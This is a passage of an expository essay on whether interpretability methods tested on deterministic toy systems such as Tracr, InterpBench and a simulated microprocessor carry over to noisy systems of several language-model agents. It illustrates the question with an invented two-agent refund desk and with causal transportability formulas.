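# Applying interpretability methods validated on deterministic toy systems to noisy systems of several language-model agents

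## Toy systems, systems of language-model agents, and what interpretability does

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why an artificial system produced the output it did. Researchers often test a new method first on a toy system, which is a small artificial system simple enough that its builder knows how it produces its outputs. The builder's knowledge serves as the ground truth, a correct explanation known independently of the method. The method passes if its answer matches the ground truth. Many toy systems are also deterministic, meaning that the same starting state always leads to the same outcome.

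Problems arise when someone wants to trust a method validated on toy systems to explain a group of language-model agents. An agent is a program that chooses actions over several steps, and is now usually a language model with tools and memory. Two runs of the same group from the same starting point may end differently, and nobody has a known correct explanation of either run to check the method against. Trusting the method there means accepting a transfer claim, which is the claim that a method that gave correct explanations in one kind of system also does so in another.

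There are practical reasons to hope such claims hold. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) lists customer service, web navigation and software engineering among the jobs that language-model agents already do, and links accountability to knowing why an agent took a particular action. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a chapter on looking inside such agents, which teaches the established methods for single models. But *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Work on systems that make a sequence of decisions has mostly used toy environments or static settings.

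### An invented refund desk

In an invented example, a company's refund desk consists of two agents. The checker compares each refund request with the company's records, and the approver then approves or refuses the payment. A wrongful refund happens only if the checker passes a request it should have stopped and the approver also wrongly approves it. A run is one complete execution, from the arrival of the request to the payment or refusal.

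In the toy version, both agents follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Suppose the checker's rule checks the month of purchase but not the year, and the approver's rule approves any refund under 50 euros. A customer who asks for 40 euros back on a lamp bought exactly a year ago then wrongly gets the refund every time they make that request, and anyone who can read the two rules can explain why.

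In the noisy version, each agent is a language model that errs in 30% of runs. Their errors are independent, so the approver's chance of a mistake is 30% whether or not the checker has made one. The request for the lamp now leads to a refund on some runs and a refusal on others. Assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple, but real agents might well err together if they are built on the same model or if the approver reads the checker's verdict before deciding.

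### What an interpretability method produces

An interpretability method produces a claim about why a system did something. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that for a neural network, a complete explanation is in a sense already available, because every output follows from the network's stored numbers by known arithmetic. But that explanation gives a human reader no understanding. People want a shorter one in terms they can follow, and it must still be faithful to what the network computes.

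Such accounts are causal claims, even without the word "cause". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that saying a component computes, mediates or controls something is a claim about causal influence, and so about what would happen if the component were different. The direct way to check such a claim is with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what else changes.

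A structural causal model is a way to write these claims down. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that gives its value from its causes and from chance. For the refund desk, let C be 1 if the checker errs and 0 otherwise, let A be the same for the approver, and let W be 1 if a wrongful refund goes out. Then

W = C × A.

In the toy version, C and A depend only on the request r, so C = f(r) and A = g(r). The noisy version adds an input for each agent, giving C = f(r, ε₁) and A = g(r, ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ represent the chance factors in that run. *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) does the same for a single language model, writing its response as z = f(x, ε), where x is the prompt and ε is a random seed. An intervention replaces one of the rules with a fixed value. For example, if A is set to 0, W is 0 in every run, whatever the checker does.

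The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes this framework as the most popular current way to connect causes with claims about what would have happened otherwise. What counts as a cause, however, depends a good deal on choices made by the person who builds the model. According to *Causes and Explanations*, the same event can count as a cause in one model and not in a closely related one. The paper treats this as an advantage, because the dispute then moves to which model represents the world better. It is also a reason for caution when judging a transfer claim, since the builder of a toy system knows which variables matter, whereas somebody has to choose them for a group of agents.

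The other common tools look inside a single language model, at its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from those activations. Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent that sometimes tried to click or type into page elements that did not exist. Their probe read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written a word, and predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A result like this shows that the activations contain information about the coming error, but, as Joshi and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses that information.

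Activation patching gives stronger evidence of causation. It replaces some activations with those from another input and records the change in output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as three passes through the model. In the first pass, the prompt is "The capital city of France is", and the model predicts Paris. In the second, Italy replaces France, and the model predicts Rome. In the third, the researcher runs the Italian prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the French pass. If the probability of Paris rises, that component carries enough of the relevant information to restore part of the original answer. The researcher can also put an Italian activation into the French pass, where a fall in the probability of Paris suggests that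 the model needed the component. The comparison is clean because the two prompts differ in only one word.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components said to carry out a given computation. Rai and colleagues give the example of a circuit made up of two attention heads in a toy language model. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. One head records, at each position, which piece of text came just before. The other uses that record to continue a sequence that appeared earlier, so that after "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, a second "Mr D" raises the probability of "urs". Researchers usually support the claim that they have found a circuit by disabling its components and showing that the model's behaviour changes. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence about the prompts tested and the method used to disable the components. This evidence does not show whether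 a different set of components would have passed the same test.

Single neurons in a model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder addresses this with a second network, trained to reconstruct the model's activations accurately from a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature tracks one concept. This objective does not guarantee that the features match concepts the model uses, or that another training procedure would find the same features.

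### Three differences between the two kinds of system

Noise, learned behaviour and the presence of other agents are separate obstacles, and each can occur without the others. Language-model agents usually involve all three at once, which makes it easy to treat the three as a single obstacle called "complexity".

Noise is anything that makes two runs from the same recorded starting point differ. In a language model the obvious source is sampling: the network computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random. An agent's output then affects its later inputs. In the scheme that Aghzal and colleagues use, the agent at step t reads an observation, updates its memory, and picks an action based on both. The action changes the environment, which supplies the observation for step t + 1. One different draw at the start can therefore alter every later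 input. In a deterministic system, the simplest way to test for a cause is to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. Noise makes this test unreliable because the outcome might have changed anyway.

A system can be noisy without a language model, though. For example, a short script might send each refund request to a human reviewer with probability one in ten. The script is a single program and every line is readable, but two runs over the same hundred requests will almost certainly select different requests for review.

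Learned behaviour follows a rule set by training rather than by a programmer. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) contrast a language-model agent with a cell in a classic cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update according to their neighbours' states. An observer can explain what the cell did by looking it up in a small table. No such table exists for the agent, so a method may still return an explanation, but there is no ground truth to check it against.

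A system can have this property without any noise. If a trained network with fixed weights only computes next-word probabilities for a fixed prompt, without sampling a word, it in principle produces the same numbers every time. Geiger and colleagues build their theory of faithful explanation for this case. Because their subject is neural networks, they define their causal models as deterministic and leave out probability. Their theory can support a method applied to a pass through a network, but it needs to be extended to cover a run of several sampling agents.

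Systems also differ in how many agents they have. Boids, a well-known simulation of flocking, consists of artificial birds that all follow the same few hand-written rules. Nothing in it learns, and if the starting positions are fixed and the program draws no random numbers, the flock flies the same way every time. Even so, reading one bird's rules does not reveal the shape of the flock, because that depends on where the other birds are.

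Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, make this point about language-model systems. They describe an investigator who must work out why a whole system failed from a map of the pixels that mattered to the vision component, a set of attention weights from the reasoning component and a log of tool calls. The three explanations share no common unit, so there is no obvious way to combine them. The failure is also harder to trace because a misreading at one step may have no visible effect until seven steps later. Conversely, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that a monitor may label a group's behaviour correctly and still give a weak account of the internal mechanisms that produced it.

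Najarro and colleagues are more hopeful about groups. Agents that talk to one another in ordinary language leave a readable record, which a flock or a grid of cells does not, and an experimenter can also question them. They concede that what agents write can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend combining it with other evidence. That seems right, and it limits how far the record can serve as ground truth. At the refund desk, the checker's message giving its reason for passing a request is itself an output that has to be explained.

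Of the three differences, the toy refund desk has only the last, multiple agents. The noisy version adds both noise and learned behaviour, so if a method succeeds on the toy desk and fails on the noisy one, either could be the cause. An intermediate version would help separate them. It would keep the hand-written rules but use a random-number generator to make each agent err in 30% of runs. This would add noise without learned behaviour, and the builder would still know the answer.

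### Explaining one run and explaining many

Philosophers distinguish token causation, which relates particular events, from type causation, which relates kinds of events in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the first with "The drought caused the famine" and the second with "Drowsy driving causes crashes". "Why did this customer get this refund on Tuesday?" is a question about token causation, while "Why does the desk pay wrongful refunds as often as it does?" is about type causation.

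The distinction hardly matters on the toy desk. If we correct the approver's rule and resubmit Tuesday's request, everything else repeats exactly, so the new outcome shows what would have happened on Tuesday. With noise, the second run is a new random sample and may differ from Tuesday's for reasons unrelated to the correction.

Many fresh draws give good evidence about rates, but rates do not settle what caused the outcome in a single case. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) shows why with a hypothetical aspirin trial. In the trial, 30% of patients who take aspirin lose their headache within half an hour, compared with 12% of those who do not. These two rates are what Ann needs to decide whether to take aspirin for her headache. But if she has taken it and her headache has gone, they do not settle whether the aspirin was the cause.

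Of 100 patients like Ann who all take aspirin, 30 recover. The trial indicates that about 12 of the 100 would have recovered without it, but not which 12. If all 12 are among the 30 who recovered, aspirin made the difference for the other 18, or 60% of the 30. If all 12 are among the 70 who did not recover, meaning that their headaches would have gone only without aspirin, it made the difference for all 30. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 60% and 100%. A bigger trial of the same design would measure the two recovery rates more precisely, but it could not show where in the range the probability lies, because no patient can both take the tablet and not take it.

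Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that certain extra assumptions can narrow the range to a single number. In Ann's case, if we assume that aspirin never prevents a recovery, the answer is 60%. That assumption may be reasonable in medicine, but a similar one is harder to defend for a change to a language model's instructions, which could plausibly prevent an error in one run and cause one in another.

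Joshi and colleagues make the same separation for interpretability, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. "Does changing A change B?" is on the second rung, and "For this input, would changing A have changed B?" is on the third. Evidence that answers the second-rung question is not enough to answer the third-rung one. Much published work does not yet address the many-run question. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that most studies of reasoning models examine only a single chain of thought, the text a model writes on the way to an answer, although the model could have written many others from the same prompt. They recommend resampling, which means generating a step again with the same model and context, then letting the run continue.

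Suppose the company gives its approver stricter instructions, and wrongful refunds become rarer over the next thousand runs. That is enough evidence for a manager who wants fewer wrongful refunds. But if an auditor asks her colleague whether the stricter instructions would have stopped Tuesday's refund, the colleague can answer only with a range of probabilities.

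## What success on a deterministic toy system shows

A programmer can explain every wrongful refund on the toy refund desk by reading two short rules. To test a method made for neural networks, researchers need a system that is more like a neural network but whose correct explanation someone already knows. They usually build one, and how they build it affects how much a success on it shows.

### Systems whose builder knows the answer

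Cellular automata are among the simplest deterministic toy systems. In the most basic version, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells with two states each make eight combinations, so the lookup table that explains a cell's behaviour has only eight rows. Many cells together can still produce very complex patterns, as Najarro and colleagues note.

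A reasonable method can go wrong even on a cellular automaton whose rule table is known. Suppose the rule turns a cell on if at least one of its neighbours was on, and off otherwise. Both of a cell's neighbours were on, so it came on. An investigator reruns the automaton with only the left neighbour off, then with only the right neighbour off, and the cell still comes on each time. Changing one neighbour at a time suggests that neither mattered, when either was enough. The investigator can discover the mistake by checking the rule table, and then improve the method by changing cells in pairs.

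Probes and activation patching need activations, which a cellular automaton does not have. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The programming language has two kinds of instruction, which match the two kinds of layer in a transformer. One kind computes a new value at each position in the text separately, as MLP layers do, and the other moves information between positions, as attention heads do.

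Their main example is a program that reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiler works in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations. One operation marks each position with 1 if it holds an "x" and 0 if not, and the next averages those marks.
2. It lists the values each operation could produce. This is possible because the computation is deterministic and both the vocabulary and the text length are finite.
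3. It translates each operation into a piece of network. The marking becomes an MLP block and the averaging becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers, so that each runs after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and writes to. No other variable may use that place.
6. It writes out the weights.

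The residual stream of the finished network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. If a probe finds the mark in the wrong place, or in a layer before the network has computed it, the researcher knows the result is misleading.

Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer numbers. They trained only the compression matrix and left all other weights alone. The "x" program still worked with 6 numbers instead of 14. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers produced different outputs. Their average cosine similarity to the original outputs was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The compiled network had stored each item's target position as a set of on-off switches, one per position,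 whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. Training even this one matrix changed how the network reached its answers, so the program was no longer an exact ground truth.

### Training a network to keep a known circuit

Unlike a trained network, a compiled one has mostly zero weights, and no two of its variables share space. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object that a method could do well on such networks for reasons that would not apply elsewhere. They trained 86 small transformers by gradient descent so that each contains a circuit they chose beforehand. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The last uses a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

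The training method, called strict interchange intervention training, needs two models. The high-level model H is the compiled network, whose circuit is known. The low-level model L is the network to train. The researchers first decide which component of L should do the work of each component of H. L also has spare components that correspond to nothing in H. Each round of training then takes two inputs, a base b with correct answer y and a source s, and goes through three steps:

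1. Choose a component V of H. Run H on b, but give V the value it would have had on s. Do the same in L with the component matched to V. Adjust L's weights to bring the two outputs closer together.
2. Choose a spare component U of L. Run L on b, but give U the value it would have had on s. Adjust L's weights so that the output stays at y.
3. Run L on b without any intervention, and adjust its weights so that the output is y.

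The first step uses activation patching as a training signal. It trains each matched component to do the same job as its counterpart, but it never intervenes on the spare components. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 in a single component. The network can give every answer correctly, and pass every test on the matched component, while spare components also influence the output. The second step penalises this influence, which makes the method "strict". Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until the first two kinds of intervention gave the desired output on 100% of validation inputs.

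The resulting weights look more natural. On one task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights with that of an ordinarily trained network, using the KL divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one.

They then used the 16 models to compare five variants of methods that try to find circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing connections one at a time and discarding those whose removal makes little difference. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of the network it can switch off, either whole components or single connections. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. A variant with integrated gradients smooths that estimate.

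Each method's AUROC on a model measures how well it separated the connections in the true circuit from the rest. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The middle column gives the probability that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's on a randomly chosen model, with ties counting half.

| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
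|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly beat the first two. Gupta and colleagues also count it as significantly better than subnetwork probing on connections, but the effect size of 0.54 is close to the 0.5 expected by chance and below their threshold for a "small" effect. On one of the 16 tasks, checking whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain edge attribution patching did better than ACDC.

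Edge attribution patching may have performed poorly partly because of the test itself. The method depends on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small. They suspect that training the models to a perfect score caused this.

The known circuits also have limits. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing a spare component's activations with those from another input, or with an average, almost never changed the output, but setting them to zero sometimes changed it a lot. On a task that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median spare component changed the answer on 75% of inputs. They accept that this may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can push a network into states it never normally reaches. Success on InterpBench therefore shows that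 a method can find a circuit as defined by one kind of intervention.

### A fully known chip that standard methods did not explain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether the usual methods of neuroscience could correctly explain a computer chip, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and rebuilt it as a simulation of 3,510 transistors, accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation is deterministic, and they could read or change any transistor at any time.

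Jonas and Kording broke a simulated microprocessor one transistor at a time, by forcing the transistor to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Breaking any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. No transistor on the chip is specific to one game, because each is part of a simple device, such as an adder. If breaking a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, this shows only that Donkey Kong cannot start without it.

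Next, they treated each switch from off to on as if it were a neuron firing, and compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording display is directly involved in setting brightness. They think the pattern probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

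They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the later activity of another. It correctly showed that the registers, which store small amounts of data, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both matches are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

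The simulation had no noise or missing data, so neither can explain these failures. In the lesion experiment, breaking one of those transistors did stop one game and leave the others running, but it does not follow that the transistor is for that game. Engineers explain the chip in terms of adders and registers, each made of many transistors, and none of the methods looked for parts at that level. Three games also give too little variety to separate one function from another. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was carrying out.

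One objection to the study is that an engineer would instead write small test programs, each using one function of the chip. Jonas and Kording avoided this because neuroscientists cannot do the same with a brain. People who study language models can, because they choose the prompts, so the result is less discouraging for them. But they can easily make the same mistakes. Disabling an attention head and measuring the drop in a benchmark score is a lesion study, and a probe can mislead in the same way as the brightness curves.

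### What toy systems satisfy by construction

The compiled networks, the InterpBench models and the simulated chip share five properties. The builder gets these properties without effort, so researchers can easily overlook how much a method depends on them.

- The same input always produces the same result. Activation patching, lesion studies and interchange interventions all rely on this when they attribute the whole difference between two runs to one change.
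- The researcher can read and overwrite every internal value. Circuit discovery depends on this most heavily, because it cannot find a connection that nobody recorded. Probes and sparse autoencoders need access to at least the layer they read.
- The inputs come from a fixed distribution. Probes and sparse autoencoders learn from a sample of activations and may fail on inputs unlike that sample. Replacing an activation with its average also requires a dataset to average over. Even the InterpBench circuits depend on this property, since training stops the spare components from affecting the output only on inputs from the task.
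- All the computation happens in one place, within a single network or chip. A circuit is by definition part of one network, and ACDC searches backwards from that network's output. The toy refund desk lacks this property because it has two agents.
- Nobody outside the system acts on it or reacts to it during a run. Without this, the effect of an intervention could include somebody else's response to it. Granger causality has a further problem, because an unrecorded influence on two regions can make one seem to drive the other. The chip had no outside actor because nobody was playing the games. The simulator was too slow for play, and it had no working controls.

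A language model that browses the live web can lack all five properties. Success on a toy system shows that a method can work when all five hold, but not which of them the method requires. To find out, a researcher has to remove one property at a time and repeat the test. The version of the refund desk with hand-written rules and random errors removes only exact repetition.

### How much a success or a failure counts

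The main argument for toy systems is that they are the only place where anyone can be certain that an explanation is wrong. An earlier comparison of ACDC and subnetwork probing, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found the two methods about equal. Gupta and colleagues could tell them apart by using circuits that were known in advance. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability without such tests to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. The same reasoning applies to groups of agents, where experimenters can plant a known cause in a test system.

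Toy systems may not resemble the systems people care about, which is the main argument against them. Lindner and colleagues accept this, and describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, not a full validation. The InterpBench models address the complaint about unrealistic weights, but each is very small and performs a single task. A large language model performs many tasks, and its components may contribute to several at once. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate sparse autoencoders because the InterpBench models contain too few features for the results to mean much.

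Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which cannot find the circuit in one of their small InterpBench models will not give faithful results on a leading language model either. This would follow if the small models were easier in every respect. They probably are easier in some respects, and compiled networks are easier still. ACDC scored at least as well on compiled networks as on the strictly trained versions for most tasks. But the unusually small gradients in the InterpBench models may make them harder than ordinary networks for some methods. When a method fails on a toy system, researchers should therefore check whether the cause would also be present in the real one. The failure is good evidence against the method if it would, but weak evidence about other systems if the cause is something the builder introduced, such as those small gradients.

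A success is harder to interpret, because the method may have relied on any of the five properties. It does show that the method can find a correct explanation when one exists and conditions are good. This is worth knowing because the standard analyses of the chip did not find one.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Tracr and InterpBench tested methods that return a set of components or connections. Since then, researchers have begun to use language-model agents to run interpretability experiments and describe in words what each component does. These descriptions are harder to check. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) took the obvious approach of comparing an agent's conclusions with those of human experts.

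Researchers built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's language model, and gave it published circuits for six tasks, the largest with 64 attention heads. The agent had to work out what each component did. It could write its own prompts, patch activations, see which words a head attended to, and read the unfinished predictions at each layer of the model under study. Another language model, GPT-5, then judged which of the experts' descriptions each of the agent's answers matched. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but overall it did no better than Claude Opus 4.1 working in a single pass from a fixed set of results.

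The problem was with the expert answers used to grade the agent. Experts had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the piece of text just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head differently would lose marks for an answer that might be correct. Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem with the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects on the output than some inside it.

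The agent might also have already known the published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the components and their functions from memory. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering it too. To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so it was not working from memory alone. With less shuffling, its accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real results may still have been clear enough to use. Tracr can avoid this problem, because a researcher can use it to compile a new program that no language model has seen.

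For ordinary networks, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require knowing the correct grouping of attention heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The size of the change gives a distance between the two heads. A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group, and a silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five of the tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, which was better than the random groupings' −0.28 to −0.18 but far below the maximum of 1.

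The new score also agreed with the experts much more on some models than on others. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the agent's higher-scoring groupings tended to be closer to the experts', with a rank correlation of 0.74. For the same task in Pythia-160M, the correlation was only 0.03. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. It also checks only the grouping, so a set of heads could be perfectly interchangeable and still have the wrong description.

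## How to state what is supposed to transfer

Suppose a method correctly identifies both faulty rules in the toy refund desk from the records of many runs, including the checker's failure to look at the year of purchase. The prediction that this result will "carry over" to a desk run by language models could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### Three claims about one result

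The method claim is that the same procedure will also give correct explanations of the new desk, even if they differ from those of the old desk. To refute it, a critic needs a set of cases where the true cause is known and the method gets it wrong more often than the claim allows.

The mechanism claim is that the new checker also ignores the year. An investigator can test this without the method by changing only the year on a request and running the checker many times on each version. If the checker passes the two versions at clearly different rates, the claim is false.

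The action claim is that a change based on the explanation will have the predicted effect. Suppose the predicted effect of telling the checker to compare full dates is a drop of 20 percentage points in the rate of wrongful refunds. If the company gives that instruction and the rate falls by only 3 points, the claim is false.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The instruction might work even though the new checker never ignored the year, because it makes the checker more careful in general. Or the checker might ignore both the year and the instruction. Joshi and colleagues list two recurring problems in research on language models: findings that do not generalise, and causal interpretations that go further than the evidence. Treating the three claims as one makes both problems more likely. The tests on compiled networks and on InterpBench supported only method claims,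 since nobody expected to find their circuits in other systems.

### Moving an effect from one system to another

An action claim contains a number, and it may be possible to correct a number measured on one system for differences in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is possible. They call a result's ability to move to a new setting transportability, and set out to state the assumptions it requires. They complain that earlier writing on the subject mostly lists threats, meaning things that can go wrong in the move.

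In their opening example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and Σ_z means the sum over all age groups. The term do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x rather than observing who chooses it. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among people in age group z who receive x, which the Los Angeles trial measures. The asterisk marks the target population, so P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in age group z, which a census can supply. The left-hand side is the probability of y if everyone in New York received x, which nobody has tested.

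The same formula works for an invented refund desk with hand-written rules and random errors. The desk should refuse every request in this example, and half of the requests are hard. The intervention makes the approver open the purchase record before deciding.

| Type of request | Wrongful refunds without the intervention | Wrongful refunds with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
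| Easy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average effect is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A second office uses the same software, but only 10% of its requests are hard. The formula gives a wrongful refund rate there of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 without the intervention and 0.1 with it, so the effect is 0.26. A manager who assumed the effect was still 0.5 would overestimate the benefit by nearly a factor of two.

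Pearl and Bareinboim trace the arithmetic to a century-old practice in demography. *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a critical review of Pearl's popular book, argues that statisticians could already handle such problems with methods such as poststratification, which also reweights estimates by group. That seems fair for the calculation itself, but Pearl and Bareinboim's main addition is a way to work out from a diagram whether the calculation is valid.

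A selection diagram starts from a causal diagram that both systems share, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The analyst then adds a node S that points to each variable whose rule or chance factors might differ between the two systems. If S does not point to a variable, the analyst is assuming that both systems produce it in the same way. For the two offices, S points only to the difficulty of the request.

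The formula holds under two conditions. First, we must have measured Z in both systems, and the intervention must not affect it. Second, Y must be independent of S given Z and X in the diagram with all arrows into X removed. This means that once the experimenter has set X and we know Z, knowing which system we are in tells us nothing more about Y. The systems may differ in who normally gets the treatment, because the experimenter assigns it.

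It is easy to choose the wrong Z. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is correlated with age but does not itself change how people respond. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill may differ greatly in age and so respond differently. At the refund desk, the length of a request might stand in for its difficulty. But long requests could be mostly hard at one office and mostly chatty at the other, so the effect among long requests would differ between the offices even though the software is identical.

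Pearl and Bareinboim also show that the same observed data can fit two diagrams that require different formulas. Researchers therefore have to justify each missing S from what they know about the systems. Someone who built two refund desks can do this more easily than an epidemiologist comparing two cities, because the builder has a list of what she changed.

### When a language model replaces a rule

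Suppose the second office also replaces the approver's rule with a language model. This changes the process that produces the refund, so the diagram needs an arrow from S directly to Y. No choice of Z can then separate S from Y, so the reweighting formula no longer applies.

The effect within each class may have changed. If it is now 0.4 in hard cases and 0.1 in easy ones, the average is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, half the reweighted estimate. The effect in easy cases could also be negative, if the purchase record distracts the model. More runs of the old desk would not help, because they don't show how the new approver responds to the record.

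The company can still measure the effect at the new desk. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect "trivially transportable" when data from the target alone are enough to estimate it. In that case the estimate uses no data from the toy system, though the toy system may still have shown that the method works.

A partial replacement leaves more to borrow. Suppose a language model replaces only the checker, and the approver is still a script that sees nothing but the checker's verdict. Let x be the checker's instructions and z its verdict. Because the instructions affect the verdict, the weights have to come from the target under each set of instructions:

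P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)).

Suppose data from the old desk show that the approver pays 90% of bad requests that the checker passed and 5% of those that the checker stopped. The company then tests the new checker by itself, and it passes 40% of bad requests under the old instructions and 20% under stricter ones. The predicted rate of wrongful refunds is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39 under the old instructions and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22 under the stricter ones. This calculation would fail if the approver also read the request, because a confusing request could mislead both agents. Z would then have to include the difficulty of the request as well as the verdict.

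*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) extends the approach to arbitrary selection diagrams, including some for which no valid formula exists. If S points to every variable, the systems share no mechanism we can rely on, and nothing transfers. A desk where language models have replaced all the rules is close to this case, so an action claim about it needs measurements from the desk itself.

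### What makes a high-level explanation faithful

Claiming that two systems share a mechanism requires a definition of "the same mechanism", because a hand-written rule and a language model have no parts in common. Causal abstraction provides one by comparing each system with a simpler model. Geiger and colleagues start with a low-level model L, which contains every number in a network, and a high-level model H, which is the proposed explanation. An alignment gives each variable in H its own group of variables in L and a map from the group's values to the variable's values. It can leave out some variables in L.

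The alignment determines two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of L into a state of H. The other, written ω, turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. The explanation H is faithful if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

L_i is the low-level model after intervention i, and Solve gives the values that all its variables then take. We get the left-hand side by intervening on the network, letting it run and translating the result. We get the right-hand side by translating the intervention first and then applying it to the explanation. The two sides must agree every time, so an explanation that only predicts the network's answers on ordinary inputs is not enough.

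Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. Their high-level algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second does (Y₂), then compares the results. The network has three hidden layers of eight neurons. They align the first four neurons of the first layer with Y₁ and the other four with Y₂.

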